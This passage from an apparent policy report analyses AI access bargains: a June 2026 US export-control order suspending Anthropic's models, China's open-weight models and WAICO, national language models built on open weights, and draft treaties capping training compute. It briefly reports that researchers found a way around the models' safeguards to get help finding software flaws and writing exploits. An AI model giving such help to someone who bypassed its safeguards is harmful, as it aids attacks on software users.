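All these rules concerned chips or weights. Customers of hosted models had little reason to think that export controls applied to them until 12 June 2026, when Commerce sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, which was for selected users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

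The order reportedly followed another American company's warning to officials. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and users could use it to get help finding unknown software flaws and writing attacks that exploited them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce did not publish the letter, so customers couldn't check its reasoning.

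On 26 June, Commerce let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to regain access. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model ordinary customers used, remained unavailable.

Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not go on general sale. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

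The legal argument was new because Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights, and because it treated remote use through an API as an export. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had taken the opposite view of remote software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that Congress was considering a bill to create this power. One of the two legal grounds was the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. That provision applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

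A foreign government shouldn't rely on that argument to protect its supply. The Commerce Department lifted the order without renouncing the power to issue another, and a court case could easily take longer than the 18 days the order lasted.

### Models offered only to selected users

The June events also showed that a model can be on offer but unavailable to most countries. Sobhan describes a voluntary scheme, created by an executive order of 2 June, that lets the US government examine a developer's strongest models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of such partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not think the process was optimal.

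A state should therefore ask whether its guarantee covers these early releases. In the worked example, a guarantee of "frontier access" would lose more than a third of its value if it covered only the models on public sale.

Delay matters too. If the best model's value doubles yearly and free models are four months behind, the guarantee adds 21% when the state gets each new model at once. If the state waits a month for approval, the figure is

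e^(−g/12) − e^(−g/3) = 15%.

A contract that promises access "subject to review" needs a deadline for the review.

### Leverage, and what using it costs

In June, one letter cut off foreign users within a day, and no foreign government could prevent it. A supplier with that power can credibly threaten to cut off a state that breaks an agreement.

The power was poorly targeted, though, and Anthropic lost its American customers along with the foreign ones. A supplier will hesitate to make a threat that hurts its own economy. A treaty supplier could probably target a cutoff better with some preparation, because blocking a single country is easier than checking every user's nationality.

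The grounds for the order are more troubling for an access bargain. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 because of a weakness in the product and a decision in Washington, and they would have lost it even if they had complied with every term of their contracts. A state that signs an access bargain would want the supplier's government to give up its right to suspend access for reasons unrelated to the agreement, but a government worried about cyber attacks may refuse.

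The cost of a suspension depends on whether the buyer has a fallback. Suppose the country in the worked example lost every American frontier model for 19 days, the time from the order to Fable 5's return. If its users could switch to free models immediately, it would lose 19 days of what the guarantee adds, or about $7 million. With no substitute ready, it would lose 19 days of AI's full value, or about $52 million. The $45 million difference is a reason to keep downloaded weights, and somewhere to run them, even after signing, and doing so also makes a state harder to threaten.

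Some European lawmakers drew a similar conclusion, according to Sobhan, calling the American power a "kill switch" and saying the European Union needed its own AI. There is much less evidence that buyers changed what they used. The growth of open-weight models on Vercel's service between April and July was mainly in simpler work, so price explains it better than any fear of being cut off that the suspension caused. Weekly figures that separated foreign customers from American ones would be a better test.

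## Comparing China's open-weight models as a rival offer

A government that worries about losing access to American models can download Chinese ones without limiting its own AI development, and no supplier can switch off the downloaded copy. A Western supplier that wants such limits in return for access therefore competes with a free product, and with the cheap hosting, training and diplomacy that China offers alongside it.

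### Models, prices and training

Open-weight models from different Chinese companies suit different users. Alibaba, a cloud and e-commerce company, has released more than 460 models in its Qwen family (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Some have fewer than a billion parameters and run on very modest hardware. Moonshot and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek is best known for its large models. A clinic with one graphics card would probably choose a Qwen model, while a ministry with a server room could consider Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM.

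Hosted versions are cheap too. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), by an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares two models that scored the same on a general index of ability in early 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. In July, an OpenRouter analyst told reporters that open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the top American ones (Quartz, 2026).

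China also offers training. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes plans for about 5,000 places, provided through centres linked to regional groups such as the African Union. Huawei has separately pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. A country that struggles to hire six engineers for its server room could gain a lot from this if the courses teach people to run models and not just to use Huawei's products.

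### WAICO and the BRICS proposal

The diplomatic part of the offer is newer. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body outside the United Nations system. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more had joined by early August. The members include Russia, South Africa, Kenya and Vietnam. They also include Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries for which the United States introduced new chip licences in November.

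WAICO's priorities are to build AI skills in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. Any state may join, and none of these priorities limits what members may build. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals.

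WAICO has members and a treaty but has so far delivered few practical benefits. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first founding member to approve the agreement in November, that there were by then 38 founding members, and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a second proposal in September at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He suggested an open-source AI community to cooperate on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026). A state should give the proposal little weight until the community has funding and a programme.

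China can't use its published models to reward states for joining either body, because outsiders can download Qwen just as easily. The models therefore add nothing to the value of membership, just as they add nothing to the value of a Western access bargain. The benefit of joining WAICO is whatever a state gets from training, contracts and a say in the rules. The models still help China recruit members. Chatham House argues that without them China's attempts to lead AI governance would lack traction.

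### How widely people use Chinese models

Three kinds of figures often appear in claims about uptake: derivatives, downloads and traffic. Derivatives are models made from an existing one, for example by fine-tuning, and Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures for them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads of about 1,500 language models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives weekly traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace.

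| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Missing from the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives on Hugging Face, summer 2026 | 151,448 (Qwen only) | 82,506 (Google only) | People who use a model unchanged, and private adaptations |
| Downloads from Hugging Face to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Other download sites, copies made inside a company, and closed models |
| OpenRouter tokens, week to 22 November 2026 | 111 trillion (six models) | 19 trillion (three models) | Developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps |

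The number of derivatives depends on the definition. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put Qwen's total at more than 113,000, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged with Qwen's name. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000. Many derivatives aren't meaningfully new models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) mentions 28,531 copies of Qwen models converted to a format for ordinary computers. If the summer total includes them, they make up nearly a fifth of it.

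China still leads under a stricter count. Lambert and Brand excluded such conversions and any derivative with five or fewer downloads, and found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023.

Download counts are a worse measure of how much a model is used. Automated software tests may download the same file thousands of times, while a bank that downloads a model once and copies it to all its servers adds only one to the total. Small models also dominate the figures. In February, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as six rival developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of downloads from Hugging Face, yet they are the closest to the frontier and the most likely to replace a guarantee of frontier access.

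Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads in six months, or about 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million for Qwen in February. Alibaba may be counting more kinds of model or more download sites, but a reader can't check this from the total alone.

OpenRouter measures use more directly. Chinese models handled at least 53% of all tokens that week, counting only the six in its top nine, and a single DeepSeek model handled 31%. The marketplace was small when Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied it, with about 1 trillion tokens a day compared with 8.6 trillion on OpenAI's own API. It has since grown about thirtyfold, but its customers are still mostly software developers who like to compare prices.

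Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Its customers therefore paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else on the marketplace. This fits the earlier evidence that buyers choose cheap models for simple work and pay for better ones when they write software.

These figures all group models by the developer's home country, not by where the users are, so a supplier negotiating with a particular state would learn little from them. American companies on OpenRouter sent at least 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from early February to early July. The evidence for developing countries is thinner. Hugging Face found that people mostly use models developed in their own region, so many of Qwen's downloads may come from China.

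### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

A free model is good advertising for a company that few foreign customers know. Customers can try the model at no cost and then pay the company to host it. Rai reports that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since it published K3.

Outsiders also improve the models for free. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. The copies of Qwen converted to run on ordinary computers are a small example. Alibaba made only 54 of the 28,531, and outsiders made the rest.

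The chip shortage is another reason Chinese companies give away weights, because downloaded models run on someone else's hardware. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. Even with that much investment, Chinese companies would struggle to host models for the whole world, and open weights let them reach customers they couldn't serve themselves.

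It is less clear how much the Chinese government directs this, but the timing suggests that companies moved first. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* describes how Baidu and Moonshot turned from mainly closed models to open ones between February and July 2025, after the success of DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese cabinet made widespread adoption the central aim of its AI policy that August.

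But the government had backed AI for years before that, and it pays some of the costs. Three provinces and regions have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, according to Luong, and Beijing subsidises access to models. Luong leaves open whether Chinese companies prefer open release or have adapted to a lack of chips. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concludes that state support has been substantial but isn't the only cause of the models' success and may not last.

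The evidence fits the view that Chinese companies release open-weight models for commercial reasons, and that the state subsidises the releases and uses them in its diplomacy. Neither the commercial nor the diplomatic motive guarantees that the releases will continue. A company with enough chips and paying customers would gain less by giving away its best model, and Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed restricting foreign downloads.

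### The dispute over strings

Those who think Chinese open-weight models come without conditions point out that users keep the file once they download it. Even users who don't run the model themselves can avoid Chinese servers. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many American users go through hosting companies that keep their data in the United States.

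Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, agrees that the weights give users real control, but argues that users still become dependent through cloud contracts, chips, engineers trained on one company's products and the need for the next release. She compares this with China's sales of telephone networks to developing countries.

In 2006, the state-controlled equipment maker ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network. Unlike Western lenders, it didn't ask Ethiopia to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government awarded enormous contracts without competition and took on more than a decade of repayments. It lost so much bargaining power that it split a later contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some.

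The comparison is weak for a downloaded model and much stronger for hardware. If the ministry with two servers replaced Kimi K3 with an American open-weight model, and all six engineers spent two months testing it and adapting their software, their time would cost $60,000. If the ministry had bought Huawei servers instead, Nvidia replacements would cost about $960,000 at the prices used earlier. A long loan or cloud contract could be even harder to leave.

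Chinese companies have begun to sell AI models together with chips and cloud services. Malaysia launched a "sovereign AI" project in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, although the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. In 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it was released. Sharma acknowledges that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so the models are only loosely tied to Chinese hardware for now.

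Censorship is a different problem because it can be trained into the model. A model that has learned to avoid a subject or give the official Chinese view will still do so on an American server. Fine-tuning can reduce this, but only after the bias has been found. Before a government uses a Chinese model in schools or public information services, it should ask the model politically sensitive questions in local languages and compare its answers with those of models from other countries.

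Ethiopia needed years and a second supplier to improve its position, but a state using open-weight models can have a second supplier from the start. Developers in Southeast Asia, for example, have deliberately built on both American and Chinese models. A state can keep its ability to switch suppliers by buying hardware and cloud services separately from its models and by testing a replacement model every year.

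### Whether American open-weight models could win users back

If developers can still switch models easily, China's lead may depend on the quality of the alternatives. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that African developers are choosing China's products rather than China itself, and might choose differently if American companies provided competitive ones. Her example is a Ugandan developer who built a language model on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work because it needed less computing power and suited speech as well as text.

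One developer is not much evidence, but some download figures support the same conclusion. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with a baseline for models of their size, adjusted for time since release. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the baseline, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well below it. There is evidently demand for American open-weight models, although these figures don't show how much of it is in Africa.

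The American supply of open models is weaker, especially at the largest sizes. In almost every month of 2026, the biggest new Chinese open model was larger than any from an American lab, and most American releases above 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese models. Larger models aren't necessarily better, but in Raschka's December figures the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was also 84 days behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

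Sharma attributes this partly to incentives. Most American labs earn money from closed models and treat open ones as a side project. Nvidia is an exception because it sells chips no matter which model the customer runs. Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer of 2026, and Gemma already competes with Qwen at small sizes. American open models are therefore closest to matching Chinese ones on the routine uses where guaranteed frontier access adds least.

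Better American open-weight models might draw developers away from China, but the United States couldn't use them to reward states for signing, any more than China can.

### The effect on a conditional offer

Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much Chinese models reduce a Western supplier's leverage. For the country in the worked example, the table compares a 93-day lag with Kimi K3.1 Pro to a 177-day lag with Ergo.

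| Growth in the value of the best model | Guarantee adds, without Chinese models | Guarantee adds, with Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates for each use, as in the worked example | $122 million | $89 million |
| Doubling each year for all uses | $285 million | $162 million |

Chinese models reduce the most the supplier can ask for by 27% in the first case and 43% in the second. The reduction is smaller in the first case because it includes $50 million of work that no free model can do. If Amazon or another American company published a model as good as Kimi, the two columns would be equal, and the supplier would lose the same leverage over states that distrust China.

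A supplier might respond by asking the state to give up Chinese models altogether. That would leave the state without its best fallback if the supplier suspended access, as the United States did in June. It would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to find a downloaded file on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. A narrower condition, such as keeping Chinese companies out of data centres that contain American chips, would be easier to check and would leave the state free to use Chinese models elsewhere.

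States are also less likely to accept limits on their own AI development when a rival supplier asks for none. The World Bank's experience suggests that a supplier facing such a rival will have to drop some conditions. It should keep those that matter most for safety, such as inspections of very large training projects, and drop those that mainly protect its companies from competition.

The supplier can ask for more where China's offer is weak. Huawei has few chips to export, and free models still lag on long software projects and cyber defence. A Western guarantee that included reliable computing power and restricted models would be harder to replace with a free model. A guarantee with terms fixed for several years would also be harder to replace, because China has made no comparable promise about future releases.

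If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, it could offer later models only to states that accepted its conditions. A state would then compare two conditional offers, with the last free models as its fallback. The Western supplier could ask for more than it can now, but only as long as China's terms were no better.

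## Building national language models on open-weight foundations

A state can also change the model it downloads. Developers in Uganda, Singapore and South Korea have further trained published models on their own languages, for a tiny fraction of what the originals cost to create. In some languages, the resulting models outperform the closed models they were tested against, which makes agreements for hosted access less attractive. The state still controls only part of what it depends on, although governments often call such models sovereign.

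### How Uganda adapted Qwen

Uganda has about 40 languages, and commercial models handle few of them well. In October 2025 the non-profit Sunbird AI, working with the government, released the Sunflower language model in two sizes, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sunflower* how they built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 3.

A team first chooses a base model that can run on its users' hardware. Munga notes that Sunbird later turned to Google's Gemma partly because its small versions can run on phones. The team then checks that the licence lets it modify the model and offer it to the public, and lets local companies sell services built on it.

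The next decision concerns the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which a model splits text. Text in languages that the original developer neglected breaks into many short fragments. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's technical report on its newest regional models, the vocabulary of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as AI Singapore's previous one. At the same price per token, a Tamil speaker would pay about five times as much to process the same page. Developers can add local fragments to the list, but they must then alter the parts of the model that read and write tokens and train the new entries, so AI Singapore left the vocabulary unchanged.

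The main step is continued pre-training, which trains the model to predict the next token in local text. Much of Uganda's material existed only on paper or in radio broadcasts, so Akera and colleagues scanned out-of-print books and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from the station Simba FM. For languages with very little text, they used a separate translation model to produce more from English. After removing duplicates and clutter, they had about 750 million characters. Training the larger model on this text took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

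A model can lose old skills while it learns new languages, so developers mix other material into the training data. The Ugandan team added examples of conversational instructions. After small trials for an earlier model, AI Singapore settled on 55% Southeast Asian text, 25% English and 20% computer code (*SEA-LION*, 2025).

Fine-tuning then teaches the model to carry out requests. Sunflower's developers used about 3,000 examples, mostly translations, and trained a small add-on instead of all the weights, which saves memory. The model still got stuck in loops and invented facts. The developers reduced both problems by training it on pairs of answers, one better than the other.

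To test the model, the team had a language model generate 100 English sentences about everyday situations, such as a visit to the doctor, and had professionals translate them into 31 languages. Volunteers also tried the model and found a mistake that a foreign developer could easily miss. When asked questions in Dopadhola, for which it had little training text, the model sometimes answered in Acholi, a related language.

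The last step is hosting. At four bits per parameter, the larger Sunflower takes up about 16 gigabytes, so it would fit on the clinic's computer from the earlier example.

Sunflower gave the best translations in 24 of the 31 languages. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how closely a translation matches a professional's.

| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | 0.435 | 0.357 |
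| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 |

Averaged over both directions, Sunflower scored 0.400, compared with 0.192 for the unmodified Qwen 3. Adaptation improved general knowledge less. On exam questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, Sunflower got 41.7% right, Qwen 3 28.2% and GPT-4o 64.8%. Both closed models are now old, so a government choosing today should repeat the tests with current ones.

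### The cost compared with training from nothing

Switzerland took the expensive route of training a model from scratch. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and released it in September 2025. The first technical report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the main training run for the 70-billion-parameter version at about 6 million chip-hours. That run took roughly three months, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

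All three projects in the table used Nvidia chips of the same generation. The costs are based on a rental price of $3 an hour per chip.

| Model | Starting point | Text for the main training run | Chip-hours | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | Qwen 3 | 750 million characters | 64 | about $200 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 33.5 billion tokens | about 8,700 | $26,000 |
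| Apertus 70B | Nothing | 15 trillion tokens | about 6 million | $18 million |

The comparison is rough because the Sunflower figure leaves out fine-tuning, the SEA-LION figure includes it, and none of the figures covers trial runs. But the differences are so large that these omissions hardly matter.

In a small project, people cost far more than chips. The Sunflower paper has 14 authors. If each had spent three months on the work and cost $60,000 a year, as assumed earlier for the ministry's engineers, their time would have cost $210,000, about a thousand times the chip bill.

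Gomes argues that open weights let countries partly bypass the hardware barrier to building their own models, and these figures support him. If the ministry's sixteen B300 chips were only as fast as the chips these projects used, they could repeat Sunflower's main training run in an afternoon and SEA-LION's whole programme in about three weeks, but training Apertus would take about 43 years.

### What Switzerland got for its money

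Apertus still trails the best free models on most tests. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the version released in October 2026, with extended reasoning switched off in every model. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 76.5%. Gemma 4 scored 90.5% and Qwen 3.5 89.5%, although both are less than half its size.

The 8-billion-parameter version did better, following precise instructions more reliably than any other model of its class in the comparison. It scored 87.1% on one test, against 84.3% for a similar-sized Qwen. But on questions about Switzerland, Apertus scored 64.6% and Qwen 67.9%, so training a national model from scratch evidently doesn't guarantee the most accurate answers about its own country.

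The Swiss did gain a model whose training data anyone can inspect, and they removed material from websites that had opted out. This could matter a great deal to a court or a regulator. South Korean industry officials told Lee (2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*) that companies may struggle to meet safety and compliance rules when they don't know where a model's training data came from.

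The Swiss can also update Apertus without waiting for another developer. They made the new 70-billion-parameter version by training the old one on 2 trillion more tokens, which improved its reasoning and enabled it to handle images and sound.

Even so, they used Chinese models in training. Qwen models graded the answers used to train Apertus on human preferences. A Qwen model also supplied the feedback in a later stage, which trained the smaller version to follow a published charter of values. Xu and colleagues had also tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers. That version followed the charter better but lost about 3% in mathematics, so they kept Qwen, though they could have done without it in that stage by accepting this modest loss.

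### South Korea's developers choose Qwen

South Korea applies a stricter test of independence. Its government has put about 200 billion won ($151 million) into a programme for home-grown models. Organisers eliminated the technology company Naver Cloud for using components from Qwen, according to Moon (2026) in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*.

Most Korean developers make a different choice. In a study for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, the business professor Choi Seong-jin examined models that Korean accounts had adapted from existing ones and published on Hugging Face. Of the 1,845 published between January and August 2026, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American models and 14.9% on Korean models. Qwen alone was the base for 864. In 2023, the Chinese share was only 1.2% and the American share was 79.5%.

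These figures describe what developers publish, which may differ from what companies use. Choi counted a student's experiment and a bank's working system as one model each. The full study, which goes back to 2023, covers 7,939 models from 1,993 accounts, or about four per account, so a few prolific developers could have a large effect on the figures. 이 (2026), in *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중*, also reports that Choi found no mention of Chinese models in the public code of 36 major Korean companies.

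In the same study, none of the 102 smaller companies surveyed said they were using Chinese AI, but 14 of 57 individual developers had code that involved Chinese models, according to *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* (李 and 唐, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. The companies may be avoiding Chinese models because they worry about leaks, or they may not know what their software suppliers use. Moon reports that some Korean services with heavy traffic already rely on Qwen and DeepSeek.

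Many Koreans read the study as a warning about dependence on China, but it also shows that developers' ties to American models were weak. The American share of new models fell by more than half within three years, and the figures give no evidence that Qwen's position is any safer. Choi argues that Korean models could win developers over if they came in many sizes, with licences that allow commercial use and good tools for fine-tuning.

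### How easily a project can change its base

AI Singapore has changed the base of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, several times. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) describes a switch from Meta's Llama to Qwen. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival approach, reports that the fourth generation included a Gemma version trained on about 500 billion extra tokens and a Qwen version trained on about 100 billion. The models released in September 2026 are built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

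The larger of the new models scored 63.4 out of 100 on AI Singapore's own regional test, compared with 49.3 for Nvidia's original. The Tamil score rose from 22 to 56 and the Burmese score from 5 to 31. The smaller model gained less, rising from 46.9 to 51.6 overall, and its general-knowledge scores fell by roughly 4 to 8 points in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. A government should therefore retest what the base model already did well.

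On its Hugging Face page, Sunbird AI lists some versions of Sunflower built on Qwen 3.5 and others built on Gemma 4.

A team that changes base models keeps its local text, its tests and most of what it has learned, but it has to repeat the training and the checks. At SEA-LION's scale, that would cost about $26,000 for chips, on top of the $60,000 in engineers' time estimated earlier for switching models. The new base can also have hidden drawbacks, such as the less efficient vocabulary that AI Singapore accepted with Nemotron 3. Still, a state could afford to change bases every year, as long as someone keeps publishing good ones.

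### What a sovereign model leaves in foreign hands

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Uganda's Ministry of ICT calls Sunflower "a symbol of inclusion, independence, and national pride". It brings more independence in some parts of the system than in others.

| | Adapted model, such as Sunflower | Model trained from nothing, such as Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | The state can keep and change its copy | Same |
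| Local text and tests | The state can own them | Same |
| Hosting | The state controls it if it has servers and staff | Same |
| Original training data | The foreign developer chose it and may not disclose it | The national team chose it |
| Next base model | A foreign developer must publish it | The national team can train it, if it has the computing power |
| Chips | Foreign suppliers | Foreign suppliers |

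The next base model matters more as time passes. Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact* mentions a five-year agreement with the ministry to build translation tools into public services. Qwen 3 will look very old by the time that agreement ends. If open releases stopped, Sunbird could keep adding Ugandan text to its existing models, but it would have no cheap way to match later gains in reasoning.

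Owning a copy doesn't remove every legal risk either. A Korean industry official warned Lee that tension between the United States and China could lead to sanctions on models from a particular country. The weights would still run, but a company that exports to the United States might be afraid to sell a service built on them.

An adapted model can also keep the political slant of its base model. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked Sunflower each of its questions three times in Luganda. The model described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denied that Xi Jinping was a dictator. These answers probably came from Qwen's training.

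When asked why Ugandan members of parliament earn so much, Sunflower replied that they work hard and that high pay attracts talent. Qwen's own models freely mention the public controversy over the salaries, so the local training seems to have introduced this bias, whether or not anyone intended it. A government that controls a national model can influence what its citizens read about the government, so independence from foreign developers does not guarantee honest answers.

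### What such a state would want from a bargain

In the worked example, better models added $27 million a year to the value of routine uses. If adapting free models to local languages made them 4% more valuable for that work, this part of the guarantee would be worth nothing. That could easily happen in a country whose languages commercial models handle badly. The other $104 million of the guarantee's value, from software and frontier-only uses, would hardly change, because training on more local text doesn't make a model better at finding security flaws.

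The supplier could win back some of the $27 million by improving its own models in local languages, as OpenAI did in Korean with GPT-5. It would need local text and testers to do this well. A state that has both could offer them in exchange for better terms.

Computing power for adapting a model is useful but too cheap to be much of an inducement. No government would accept inspectors in exchange for $26,000 worth of chip time. The computing power to train a model like Apertus would be worth about $18 million, but the agreement might forbid the project. Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it would need a licence under the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold that Trager and colleagues gave as an example.

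Adapting an open-weight model fits within most proposed limits on training compute. Sunflower's main run used at most 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than even the lowest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found. Continued pre-training of the larger SEA-LION took about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, just over twice that threshold. Both figures exclude the compute used to train the base model. If a treaty counted that too, it could forbid a language project that ran for eight hours on eight chips. A state with a national model should settle whether base-model compute counts before it signs.

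Money for collecting local text and training evaluators would help more than extra chips. A downloaded model doesn't come with that text or those evaluators, and a supplier that funds them year by year keeps some leverage. Permission to use a frontier model as a teacher could also be valuable. AI Singapore trained its new models with feedback from a published 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and a stronger teacher might have produced better models.

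The state would also want developers to keep publishing base models, since its own model can't improve much without them. A supplier could promise to do this, but states that hadn't signed an access agreement could use the new models too.

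## Listing what a state would give up by signing

Even a country that only adapts free models to its own languages could lose something by signing an access bargain, because some proposals would put its servers under foreign inspection and restrict research at its universities. How much a state gives up depends on where the agreement sets its limits, what the state might otherwise have built later, and how easily it could leave.

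### What the proposals would require

The strictest detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability, possibly for decades. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. For any permitted run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

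The draft would also require each state to register, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Inspectors would then monitor how the owners used these clusters. The state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a more flexible "conditional AI safety treaty", in which national AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. Public evaluators would examine each model above the threshold during development, and if they found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to pause the work. Cloud companies would check their customers' identities and report how much computing power those customers used. Many countries have no safety institute, so they would depend on the judgement of another country's institute.

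Neither proposal would limit ordinary use much. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and would encourage specialised work such as medical diagnosis. They include no article banning the publication of weights as such. A company with a large closed model could apparently still release it after the agreement took effect, although it could not train a bigger successor.

The exit terms differ more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the signatories couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances a state could leave on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. That would give signatories time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

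| Proposal | Limit on training | Above the limit | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, 10²³ for further training | Banned | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up or disables its registered chips |
| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | No figure, but a similar kind of limit | Banned until signatories raise the limit | Five-year term, or four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances |
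| Scholefield and colleagues | Set by safety institutes | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No exit clause among the listed provisions |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Risk assessment, and perhaps prior approval | A state without certified regulation can't import advanced chips |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A government offered the conditional treaty should ask for an exit clause before signing.

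### The day before signing and the day after

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the frontier. At the chip prices used earlier for Apertus, a run of that size would cost about $2.7 million, which most governments could afford. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $270 million. A state therefore gives up much more by promising to stay below the threshold in the MIRI draft than in a treaty aimed at the largest developers.

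The table applies the MIRI draft to three kinds of state.

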